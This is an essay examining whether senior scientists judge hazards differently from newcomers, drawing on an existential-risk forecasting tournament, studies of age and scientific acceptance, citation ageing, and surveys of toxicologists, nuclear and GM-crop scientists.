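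When the signs are weak, simple statistical rules often predict better than experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which rules beat professionals in 63 and lost in eight. Rules use weak signs more consistently than people do. But building a rule takes many similar cases, which a new risk doesn't have.

Their conclusion is about intuition, the judgment that comes to mind without calculation. It undermines a senior scientist whose only argument is a feeling, after thirty years in the field, that a new risk is nothing to worry about. It gives no reason to dismiss an expert who has worked the problem out on paper.

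### A tournament on human extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether people who know a subject judge its worst risks differently from people who are good at forecasting. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on artificial intelligence, nuclear war, biological threats or other dangers. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly over two years or less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups as having different claims to knowledge about the future.

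Participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The organizers paid for good arguments and accurate forecasts. Since nobody could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, on distant questions they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, and "extinction" meant a fall to fewer than 5,000 people.

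The median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. AI experts were the most worried about extinction caused by AI, with a median estimate of 3 per cent, compared with 2 per cent among experts on nuclear and biological risks and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.

This fits poorly with the idea that knowing a field makes people calmer about it, but the tournament did not compare senior with junior scientists, and its experts were an unusual group. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, against 9 per cent of superforecasters. The effective altruism movement takes a strong interest in extinction risks. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted by Astral Codex Ten, met no participants who seemed to have substantial expertise in machine learning.

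The superforecasters' reasons resembled the toxicologist's. McCluskey reported that many of them saw recent progress in AI as the kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before, and remembered other technologies that had changed the economy less than enthusiasts predicted. The two groups gave similar answers on subjects with a long record, such as natural pandemics and climate change, but disagreed about events that had never happened.

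Months of argument hardly moved either group. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be strange if the participants had been patiently weighing evidence. They find it easier to explain if people look to confirm what they already believe when no embarrassing result is likely to correct them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

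A smaller project afterwards gave 22 people much more time. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described it in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The worried group put the risk from AI at 25 per cent and the sceptics at 0.1 per cent. After 50 to 100 hours they understood each other's arguments well but had barely changed their estimates. Answering the most informative question that could be settled by 2030 could be expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since over the next thousand years the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance to a wider set of disasters caused by AI, against 40 per cent in the worried group.

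The estimates are shaky. Karger told Rodriguez that researchers do not know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. When the organizers asked members of the public about the chance of extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, the estimates fell by a factor of about a million. A staff member of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed views, but nobody had tested this.

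### How the forecasts turned out

The tournament also asked short-term questions, and the most recent scoring, from September 2025, covers the 38 of 172 that had an answer by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. The institute's fuller account, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants, too small to distinguish from chance. Experts and superforecasters both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend.

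On AI, both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters more so. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
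| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of the four outcomes favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. These factors can't be multiplied together as if they were independent, because all four outcomes reflect the same burst of progress. Still, scepticism based on earlier hype misled the superforecasters in the one field where such claims were no longer exaggerated.

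The experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields, experts expected more of the technology than outsiders did, and they came closer to the truth only on AI, which looks more like optimism about the technology than skill at forecasting it.

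None of this shows who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of participants' short-term forecasts and their estimates of long-term risks. The next group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

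In a separate contest that began in 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores and checked them each year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low. The researchers seem to have learned more from the same corrections, perhaps because knowing how the systems work helped them interpret surprises, but forecasts of extinction can't be checked each year in this way.

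### Knowing how a thing works

Defenders of expertise can reply that feedback is only one source of good judgment. Physicists who had to decide whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, or whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, had no accidents to count, so they calculated from known physics. Similarly, an engineer who understands why bridges stand can judge a design that nobody has built. On this view, senior scientists have earned their scepticism by understanding the mechanisms behind a risk, which a newcomer can't learn from a list of past alarms.

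A scientist who understands the mechanism can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event by breaking it into steps that have been observed before. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 100 chance of a leak in a given year, a leak has a 1 in 20 chance of infecting a worker, and an infected worker has a 1 in 10 chance of passing the disease on before doctors isolate them. The chance of an outbreak is then 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 20,000 a year.

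The answer depends on the list of steps being complete. If the laboratory has overlooked another route, such as a mislabelled sample sent to a school, and that route has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outbreak each year, the true figure is about 1 in 950. The original estimate was more than twenty times too low, although every number in it was correct. Long experience may help a scientist notice the missing route, or may make them so used to the usual routes that they stop looking for others.

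Many risks also depend on events outside the scientist's field. A virologist may know how easily a virus infects cells but have no special insight into how quickly a government would close its airports.

Kahneman and Klein say that one sign of genuine expertise is noticing when a situation is unfamiliar. They observe that engineers and weather forecasters, who get clear feedback, tend to refuse questions outside their competence. A senior toxicologist who dismisses an alarm because the compound can't pass through the skin has given a reason that a junior colleague can test in the laboratory. If the toxicologist says only that such alarms always come to nothing, the colleague can ask how many there were and how closely any resembled this one.

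## The case that training and self-selection explain the differences

A senior and a junior scientist may disagree about a danger because they trained at different times and because only some scientists stay in a field long enough to become senior, even if both know the same facts and neither has a position to protect.

Training shapes which questions scientists see as closed and which worries they see as old-fashioned. The essay *Science Progresses One Funeral At A Time* describes how this can divide two generations over a theory. Scientists who worked in the theory's best years saw its successes firsthand, while their successors read about them in textbooks and spend their careers on the results it can't explain. The two groups are likely to rate the theory very differently, even when they look at the same experiments.

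Training could also shape how scientists judge hazards. Chemists who trained just after a factory explosion might stay wary of a process for forty years, while those who trained during a long quiet spell might never think much about it. If the explosion came before the quiet spell, the older chemists would be the more worried group. Specialty may matter too, since people from different disciplines often judge the same hazard differently. The training explanation therefore predicts differences between groups, but not that the older group will be calmer.

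Self-selection could make senior scientists less worried than newcomers even if training had no effect. Suppose 100 people enter a field and 30 of them are uneasy about its dangers. Every ten years, half of the uneasy people and a tenth of the others leave. After twenty years, an average of 7.5 uneasy people and 56.7 others remain, so the uneasy share has fallen from 30 per cent to about 12 per cent. A survey would show that senior scientists worry less than newcomers, even though nobody had changed their mind. Selection can also make a field more worried, as when people take up toxicology because they are afraid of poisons.

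Researchers have mostly tested these ideas on theories and publications. The results show how much scientists' views harden with age and how much those views depend on when the scientists trained, but they don't measure anyone's judgment of a hazard.

### How old discoverers are

Kuhn's remark that revolutions start with people who are young or new to their field is partly a claim about training. If long practice, rather than age, ties scientists to the old rules, a fifty-year-old who has just changed fields should be as free of them as a graduate student.

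Discoverers are not especially young. Fischer, in *Max Planck on innovation and age*, cites the philosopher Brad Wray's finding that scientific revolutionaries were 38 on average, and that middle-aged scientists were likelier than any other age group to make revolutionary discoveries. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, worked out from biographies when each of 525 Nobel laureates had done the prizewinning work. The average age rose sharply over the twentieth century:

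| Field | Average age, work done before 1905 | Average age, work done after 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 |

Changes over time within the three fields accounted for 12.3 per cent of the variation in laureates' ages, while fixed differences between the fields accounted for only 2.5 per cent. Most of the rest was variation between individuals.

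The share of Nobel laureates in physics who did their prizewinning work by the age of 40 peaked at 78 per cent in 1934 and had fallen to 19 per cent by 2000. The peak came soon after the development of quantum mechanics, and Jones and Weinberg suggest two reasons why that period favoured the young. Much of the new physics was theoretical, and theorists among the laureates did their prizewinning work 4.4 years earlier on average than other laureates. The new physics also made older knowledge less useful. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because of a weak grasp of classical electromagnetism, but at 23 he developed matrix mechanics, an early form of quantum theory. Einstein and Paul Dirac suggested that a physicist was finished by 30, which was reasonable to think about physics at the time but was not true of chemistry or medicine, and isn't true of physics now.

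Laureates also came to spend longer in training. Early in the century most had their highest degree by the age of 25, but by its end hardly any in physics or chemistry did. But longer training alone explains little of the rise in the age at which they did their prizewinning work. Each extra year before the highest degree went with prizewinning work only 0.3 years later, so the 13.4-year rise in physics would have required about 44 more years of education. Jones and Weinberg did not identify causes, but their evidence suggests that what newcomers have to learn, and whether the old knowledge is still useful, matter more than the length of training.

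### Who accepts a new theory

Planck's complaint was about how other scientists receive a discovery. Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978), in *Planck's Principle*, examined how British scientists received Darwin's theory after *On the Origin of Species* was published in 1859. Most had accepted it by 1869, and their age in 1859 was unrelated to how quickly they did so. The small minority who still had not accepted it were almost ten years older on average. The last opponents were therefore older, as Planck's principle predicts, but most scientists accepted the theory while those opponents were still alive.

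According to Fischer, *Planck's Principle Revisited* (Levin, Stephan and Walker, 1995) tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on whether they accepted evolution. That agrees with what Hull and colleagues found among the converts but is hard to reconcile with the age of the holdouts.

McCann's *Chemistry Transformed* (1978) examined papers from 1760 to 1795 for use of Lavoisier's oxygen theory. Younger authors used it more, but only after 1785, when chemists were converting in large numbers. The earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. British scientists were also getting older on average while French ones were getting younger, and McCann thought this slowed the theory's acceptance among British scientists of every age.

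The best-known statistical result comes from economic history. Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, classified 117 people by whether they practised cliometrics, which applies economic theory and statistics to history. Year of birth made a statistically significant difference but explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in acceptance.

A figure that small could still mean a sizeable gap between old and young scholars. Suppose half the scholars in a field are old, half are young, and half of the whole field accepts a new method. If age explained 10 per cent of the variation, about 66 per cent of the young scholars would accept the method and 34 per cent of the old ones. The comparison is rough because Diamond used a version of the statistic designed for yes-or-no outcomes. Even a difference half that size would matter if the field had to vote on something.

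Diamond also tried to test the principle on marginal utility theory, which economists developed around 1871. The people in the sample who accepted it had been between 4 and 34 years old at the time. Diamond thought the test was of questionable value because there were no older economists to compare them with.

Older scientists can even be the first to change their minds. Messeri (1988), in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories*, used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to find the year each began to work on the assumption that continents move. Most geologists still rejected this idea in the early 1960s. The few who had adopted it by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not, and for those who adopted it in 1964 the difference was 23 years. After new evidence from the sea floor and earthquakes convinced many geologists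 in 1966 and 1967, the difference shrank and then reversed.

Messeri explained this by arguing that supporting a disreputable theory can damage a career, and a scientist with a secure post can take that risk more safely. Once the theory is respectable, the risk disappears, and younger scientists, who have less invested in the old ideas, adopt it faster. The chemists McCann studied fit this pattern too, since the first converts to the oxygen theory were middle-aged and the young followed when it was safe. In both cases the average ages are based on a small number of early adopters.

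Messeri also checked the ages of the scientists in Planck's own dispute. Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, while Boltzmann, whose work helped persuade the field, was fourteen years older.

All these studies concern theories that succeeded, so they can't show whether the young converts were better judges or just quicker to adopt anything new. The difference matters for hazards because a scientist who believes every warning will believe the true ones early, along with many false ones.

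### Who tries new ideas

A scientist can accept a theory without using it. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) used the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 to identify new ideas and see who built on them. Papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. In the working paper, as quoted in *Diverse: Issues In Higher Education*, they concluded that "perhaps Charles Darwin and Max Planck were right". They thought progress depends less on the number of geniuses than on the number of scientists willing to try out other people's ideas.

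However, teams with a young first author and a more experienced last author were more likely to try newer ideas than any other combination, so the senior scientists on these teams were not keeping new ideas out. The last author, usually the head of the laboratory, may know which new ideas deserve a student's time, or may just have the money and equipment to try them. Adventurous students may also seek out adventurous supervisors.

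Older scientists may have a sensible reason to leave new methods to their students. Diamond observed that economic theories of how people invest in their skills seem to predict that older scientists will be slower to accept new ideas, because they have fewer years left to use what they learn. Suppose a technique takes two years to master and everyone retires at 67. A researcher of 35 would have 30 years to use it, and one of 62 would have three. The older researcher might decide not to learn the technique even if they thought it was excellent.

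This reason applies less to hazards, because reading the evidence on a danger takes far less time than mastering a technique. A scientist close to retirement could therefore still be open to a warning.

### Following the same people

Comparing young and old authors at one time can't show whether ageing or training makes them different. Suppose that in 2015, scientists who started their careers in 1975 cite work that is twelve years old on average, while beginners cite work that is eight years old. The older group may have learned to rely on older literature and already cited twelve-year-old work in 1975, which would be a cohort effect. Or they may have cited eight-year-old work in 1975 and turned to older work later, which would be an experience effect. Both would produce the same figures for 2015, so a researcher would have to look at what the older group cited early in their careers.

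*The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) compared professors of different ages using their papers from 2000 to 2007. Professors past the age of about 40 seemed to keep to a basic set of references and follow new publications less actively. But the older and younger professors were different people, so the comparison can't show whether individuals changed as they aged. According to the paper, only a study that followed one cohort for decades could show whether the most productive professors over 60 had also been productive when young.

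In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans tracked about 1.1 million individual scholars through their careers, all of whom published at least ten papers over twenty years or more. The average age of the work these scholars cited rose from eight years at the start of a career to twelve years after forty years, or about one month per year of publishing. It rose fastest in mathematics, by about 1.7 months a year, and slowest in medicine, by about half a month.

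Scholars who began in the 1960s, 1970s, 1980s and 1990s all drifted in the same direction. If the gap between old and young were only a cohort effect, each generation would have stayed at its own level, so this is good evidence that individuals change over their careers.

When researchers follow scientists over time, they can mistake changes that affect everyone for effects of ageing. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that the average age of references in scientific papers has been rising for a century, so a scientist who only kept pace with everyone else would also appear to drift toward older work. Cui and colleagues allowed for this by comparing their scholars with the average for all papers, and the scholars' references still aged faster. Their sample leaves out people who published for less than twenty years, and the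 effect might be different among them.

The drift is slow, at about a month per year. If scientists read nothing new after the doctorate, the literature they cited would grow a year older every year. The scholars in the study evidently replaced most of their references, but they kept some from their youth. When Cui and colleagues identified the work each scholar cited most over a career, it had most often been published just before the scholar's first paper.

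Training and ageing are therefore hard to separate, even with good data. Scientists hold on to some of what they read as students, which depends on when they trained, and that reading becomes more dated as they age.

Incumbency bias may also play a part. Scholars whose most cited paper came in their first five years drifted towards older literature faster than those whose most cited paper came after more than twenty years. Cui and colleagues attribute this to scientists managing their reputations and staying with the topics that won them early acclaim. Ageing alone should not produce this difference.

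Cui and colleagues go further and argue that older scientists defend their fields against newcomers. They used a language-processing model to sort about 236 million citations by purpose. Scientists were more likely to criticize papers by people younger than themselves, and the share of papers containing at least one critical citation rose by about 15 per cent over a thirty-year career. But "critical" here means any citation that the model labelled as comparing or contrasting. If a chemist wrote that a new compound melted at a higher temperature than one in an earlier study, this would probably count as criticism, even if the chemist did not dispute the earlier study.

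### The argument over disruption

A further analysis by Cui and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, covered more than 12 million scientists from 1960 to 2020, according to Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026). Older scientists were better at connecting existing ideas but less likely to produce disruptive work that changes a field's direction.

The finding about disruption depends on an index calculated from citations. An article's score is the number of later papers that cite it but not its references, minus the number that cite both, all divided by the number that cite the article, its references or both. Larrègue and Gingras note that two citations of the first kind and one of the second give (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, so an article that only three papers ever cited can have a positive score.

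Larrègue and Gingras also used Cui and colleagues' data to rank countries by the share of their articles scoring above zero on the disruption index. Iraq came first with 57.5 per cent, followed by Nigeria with 56 per cent. India had 34.3 per cent and China 26.9 per cent, although all four countries are supposed to benefit from young researchers and the average career age in China, Iraq and Nigeria was almost the same. Larrègue and Gingras doubt that Iraqi scientists are making breakthroughs at this rate, and think the index mostly reflects referencing habits. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025), which re-examined the result on ageing scientists using other citation indices, also calls for reassessing what the disruption index measures.

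Cui and colleagues also tested the effect of the United States abolishing mandatory retirement in 1994 by comparing the references of American and British scientists before and after the change. They concluded that keeping older researchers in their jobs had caused American science to rely on older literature. Larrègue and Gingras reply that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was only about 0.3 years. When they extended the comparison to a longer period, they found the general rise in the age of references in both databases they used. So the policy change provides little evidence that older scientists held their colleagues back.

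These objections don't affect the slow drift towards older references, which Cui and colleagues measured without the disruption index. However, the drift can reverse. Jones and Weinberg compared physicists with themselves at different points in their careers and found that the tendency to cite recent papers peaked in 1920. Established physicists had moved to the new frontier as quantum theory developed, so the change did not come only from young people replacing them. This period effect suggests that a big enough discovery can overcome decades of habit.

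### Becoming a newcomer again

If Kuhn was right that being new to a field matters as well as being young, scientists who keep changing fields should stay innovative for longer. Lin, Risha and colleagues (*The Longevity of Innovation*, 2026) tested this by measuring how quickly scientists enter new fields as they publish. They found that the number of fields a scientist has worked in grows roughly in proportion to N^β, where N is the number of papers and β varies between scientists.

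A scientist with a higher β keeps moving into new fields. Herbert Simon, whose work ranged from cognitive psychology to economics and computer science, had a β of 0.72. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had a β of 0.23. If each scientist's first paper covered one field, the formula would give about 28 fields for Simon after 100 papers (100^0.72) and about three for Abbiendi (100^0.23).

Lin and colleagues then looked at 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years. The chance that a paper would be among the 5 per cent most disruptive fell with career age for both generalists (the quarter with the highest β) and specialists (the quarter with the lowest). But generalists late in their careers did about as well as specialists at the start of theirs. Generalists also relied less on references from their early years. They published fewer papers, however, which is probably a drawback of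 this kind of career.

Lin and colleagues used the same disputed index of disruption, and they calculated β from each scientist's whole career. Unusually curious people may both change fields often and write unusual papers, in which case changing fields would not be what kept their work fresh. Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern without using the index. Scholars who took up new topics, moved to new institutions or worked with younger co-authors cited more recent literature than their peers. This also leaves open whether these changes led them to cite newer work or whether people who seek such changes would have done so anyway.

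Training seems to affect how widely scientists range. Among 87,840 scientists with known advisers, Lin and colleagues found that scientists tended to resemble their advisers in β. The resemblance was weaker for students whom an adviser took on later. Some of the resemblance may come from students choosing like-minded advisers.

They also found that the share of generalists among new scientists fell during the twentieth century in all ten disciplines they examined. If changing fields keeps scientists open to new ideas, the generation now starting out may become set in its ways sooner than its teachers did, which would work against Planck's principle.

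### What carries over to dangers

The evidence supports a weak effect of age on whether scientists accept a major theory, and the first geologists to accept that continents move were older than their colleagues. Age has a clearer effect on scientists' own work. Younger researchers try more new ideas, and individuals drift slowly towards older literature as their careers go on, partly because of their training. Early success speeds up this drift.

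Self-selection is harder to test in this way. People who leave a field usually stop publishing in it, so studies based on long publication records can't show whether they left because they disagreed with their colleagues. A gap in risk estimates could come largely from such departures without these studies revealing the cause.

Messeri's explanation may be the most useful one for hazards because it concerns the personal risk of speaking up. A doctoral student who thinks a laboratory's work is dangerous is in a similar position to a young geologist who favoured continental drift in 1962. An established scientist who shares the worry can say so more safely. If this is right, senior scientists may be among the first to give a controversial warning in public, even in a field where their juniors worry more in private. Researchers could test this by comparing what scientists of different ranks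 say under their own names with what they say in anonymous surveys.

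## Whether scientists rate their own field's hazards lower

Several surveys have asked scientists about dangers ranging from pesticides to nuclear waste. If scientists play down hazards in their own work, those who make a technology, or whose employers sell it, should rate its risks lower than other scientists do. Most of the surveys compare employers or fields, and only a few report on age or years of experience, so they are better evidence about incumbency and selection than about seniority.

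### Toxicologists and their employers

*Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarizes a survey of 170 members of the Society of Toxicology in the United States and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The full article on the survey appeared in 1992 under Neil's former surname, Kraus. Toxicologists in industry, who have an obvious stake in whether chemicals are safe, saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

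The clearest difference concerned tests on animals, which toxicologists rely on to predict harm to people. The survey asked whether, if a study produces evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, put the same question to Canada's society of toxicologists, and 150 of its 490 members replied. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, did so in Britain, where 312 of 857 replied. These are the percentages who agreed:

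| Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

Industry toxicologists agreed least often in all three countries, although the gap between industry and universities was much smaller outside the United States. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so the 16-point gap there has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The consistent pattern across the three countries is better evidence than the Canadian or British figures alone.

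Another question, which did not mention cancer, asked whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. In Britain, 51.7 per cent of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 36.9 per cent of academics. When the question mentioned evidence of cancer, agreement was 22 points lower among industry toxicologists and two points higher among academics. Industry toxicologists apparently trusted animal tests more than academics did, except when the tests found evidence of cancer.

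This pattern could reflect incumbency bias, but it also has an innocent explanation. Most British toxicologists (85.5 per cent) thought that animal studies overestimate the risk of cancer in humans because some of the effects occur only at high doses. Someone who believes this can, without contradiction, trust an animal test that finds no tumours and doubt one that finds them. In the Canadian survey, toxicologists in industry also had more experience of testing products, so they may have seen more false alarms.

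Answers about other hazards suggest that industry toxicologists were calmer about risk in general. British academics were at least 15 percentage points more likely than industry employees to rate each of six hazards as a moderate or high risk: prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs, workplace chemical pollution, alcohol, suntanning and nuclear reactors. A drug company has a stake in how people see its medicines, but little in how they see suntanning. In Canada, toxicologists who thought nuclear power was risky also tended to think street drugs were risky (a correlation of 0.32). *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that worldviews and values influence scientists' views of risk, particularly when they are working at the limits of their expertise. People with a relaxed view of risk may be more willing to work for a chemical company in the first place.

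The respondents' sex explains little of the gap. Women were 38.1 per cent of the British academics and 22.9 per cent of the industry employees, and they rated nearly every hazard higher than men did. But even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to call a hazard serious, the higher share of women among the academics would produce a gap of only about three points (0.20 × 15.2). The respondents in industry, government and universities also did different kinds of work, and Slovic and colleagues thought further research was needed to separate these causes.

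### Nuclear waste

Whether scientists worry about nuclear waste depends on their discipline and employer. For *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal laboratory in New Mexico, paid for the work. Of the 1,011 scientists who replied, 31 per cent thought temporary storage of the waste posed "a lot of" or "extreme" risk, compared with 59 per cent of 1,098 members of the public.

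The scientists were less concerned than the public about radioactive waste but about as concerned about six other hazards, which ranged from handguns to saccharin. Respondents also rated how critical it was for government to reduce various risks, on a scale from 1 to 10. Scientists gave radioactive waste an average of 7.66, and the public gave it 8.45. For the other six hazards, the averages were 5.11 for scientists and 5.20 for the public. Members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organization, gave higher ratings to both, averaging 9.23 for radioactive waste and 5.95 for the other hazards.

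Barke and Jenkins-Smith's *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), apparently based on the same survey, reports that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk overall and were more opposed to imposing risks on people who had not consented.

This loosely fits the idea that people play down the hazards of their own field. Physicists and engineers are closer to nuclear technology than biologists are, but many of the physicists had probably never worked on a reactor or its waste. Biologists study what radiation does to living things, so its hazards are partly in their field too.

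Employers made a difference regardless of discipline. Scientists in universities and in state and local government saw greater nuclear risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organizations or for private research laboratories. Government scientists were therefore in both groups. Federal scientists had a stake even without a profit motive, because the federal government produced much of the waste the two states were arguing about.

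### People who make a technology and people who study its effects

Genetically modified (GM) crops offer a closer test, because some scientists create them and others study the ecosystems where farmers grow them. For *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops* (2007), Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists. Each scientist sorted 36 statements about GM crops from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with a fixed number at each point on the scale so that nobody could agree strongly with everything. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to group scientists who had sorted the statements in similar ways.

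The analysis produced two main groups. One group, with 31 members, stressed that the environmental effects were unpredictable, and was moderately negative about GM crops. The other, with 25, thought the crops were useful and no riskier in kind than conventional ones. The split followed both training and money:

| Scientists | Stressed unpredictable effects | Saw no special risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ecologists | 13 | 0 |
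| Molecular biologists, public funding only | 7 | 7 |
| Molecular biologists, some or all funding from the GM industry | 1 | 15 |
| Conventional plant breeders | 4 | 2 |
| Others | 6 | 1 |

Molecular biologists with only public funding were evenly divided over the crops, while almost all of those with industry funding supported them. Both groups were in the same discipline, so discipline can't explain this difference.

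Funding can't explain everything either. Among publicly funded scientists doing basic research in universities, all 11 ecologists stressed unpredictability, but only two of the six molecular biologists did. The numbers are small, but if discipline made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 160 chance that all four scientists who saw no special risk would be molecular biologists.

Kvakkestad and colleagues could not tell whether institutions change scientists' views or recruit people who already hold them. Four of the eight molecular biologists who stressed unpredictability worked on risk at a foundation set up to be independent of industry, and they may have become cautious there or gone there because they were already cautious.

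The split does not show which group was right. The two groups seldom contradicted each other outright and mostly felt strongly about different things. The scientists who stressed unpredictability agreed most strongly that ecosystems are too complex for anyone to predict the risk. The other group was nearly neutral on that statement and agreed most strongly that GM crops raise the same kinds of environmental issue as conventional ones. Both statements could be true. Ecologists may see dangers that molecular biologists have never had to think about, or they may see danger in any disturbance of an ecosystem. To find out, someone would have to compare each group's expectations with what the crops did in the field.

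Ecologists could also have a stake, since concern about GM crops creates demand for ecological research. Treating them as a neutral standard would mean assuming that the molecular biologists were wrong.

Researchers have found a similar division over nanomaterials, substances whose particles or structures are so small that they can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. In 2007 Maria Powell reported interviews with 20 scientists at a major American research university. "Upstream" scientists, who developed the materials, mostly thought that nanotechnology posed no new or substantial risks. "Downstream" scientists, such as toxicologists, who studied the effects, mostly worried about unforeseen and possibly substantial risks. Much of the disagreement was over whether the materials were new. A chemist who sees a nanoparticle as a smaller piece of a familiar compound will expect it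 to have the same hazards as that compound.

*Scientists’ Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials*, an ethnographic study, found that scientists who developed nanomaterials and scientists who studied their effects had the same norms of safe conduct in the laboratory. But the developers played down the risk and spoke of the new materials with affection, while the scientists who studied effects thought some of the materials might be highly dangerous. So developers can be careful with a substance in the laboratory without worrying much about what happens after it leaves.

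Nanotechnology is also the main case in which scientists were more worried than the public. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues asked 363 American nanotechnology researchers and 1,015 adults identically worded questions (*Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, 2007). The researchers were more optimistic about the benefits and less worried about lost privacy, terrorism, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots. But they were more worried about pollution and new health problems. More than 30 per cent of the scientists were concerned about health risks, against 20 per cent of the public, according to Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007).

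These researchers were judging their own field, so the result counts against any general rule that scientists play down their own hazards. They worried about the two risks closest to laboratory science, while the public worried about the more political ones. The lead author, Dietram Scheufele, explained that the scientists were saying "we don't know. The research hasn't been done," rather than reporting known problems. Scheufele and colleagues also noted that scientists and policymakers had been debating the shortage of safety research, mostly without the public noticing, so some of the difference may come from scientists having heard of the problem.

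Scientists give up little by calling for more research, and it may bring them grants. The survey does not show whether the same researchers would have supported delaying or banning their own products, a harder test of how seriously they take a risk.

### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described how the engineers who produced the accuracy estimates knew how many assumptions went into them and had doubts. People committed to the missile programme who did not produce the estimates tended to trust them, contrary to the common expectation that a technology's developers are the most complacent about it. The most doubtful people were those hostile to the programme or committed to a rival weapon, such as the bomber.

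MacKenzie drew this as a curve of uncertainty against distance from the production of the knowledge. Uncertainty starts fairly high, dips into the "certainty trough", then climbs to its highest point. According to MacKenzie, a programme manager should be more confident than an engineer developing the technology. If developers are the most complacent, the engineer should be at least as confident as the manager. Both accounts expect outsiders to be the most doubtful, so comparing developers with outsiders cannot show which is right.

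Surveys of scientists mostly leave out the managers, sales staff and officials who promote a technology without working on it. At first sight, the survey results suggest that developers are complacent about risk. All 11 surveyed scientists who worked for the GM industry thought the crops posed no special risk, and the developers of nanomaterials played down the dangers.

However, MacKenzie measures distance from the people who produce a particular piece of knowledge. A molecular biologist who designs a crop produces knowledge about its genes, but knowledge about its effects on wild plants and insects comes largely from ecologists, and the molecular biologist uses it second-hand. On environmental harm, then, the ecologists stand closest and the developers are one step away, in the trough. The same is true of toxicologists and the makers of nanomaterials.

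This reading fits the data, but perhaps too easily, because anyone can rearrange the groups to produce the curve after seeing their answers. To test it fairly, a researcher would have to decide how far each group is from the evidence on a hazard before asking for its opinion, and include the promoters as well as the developers.

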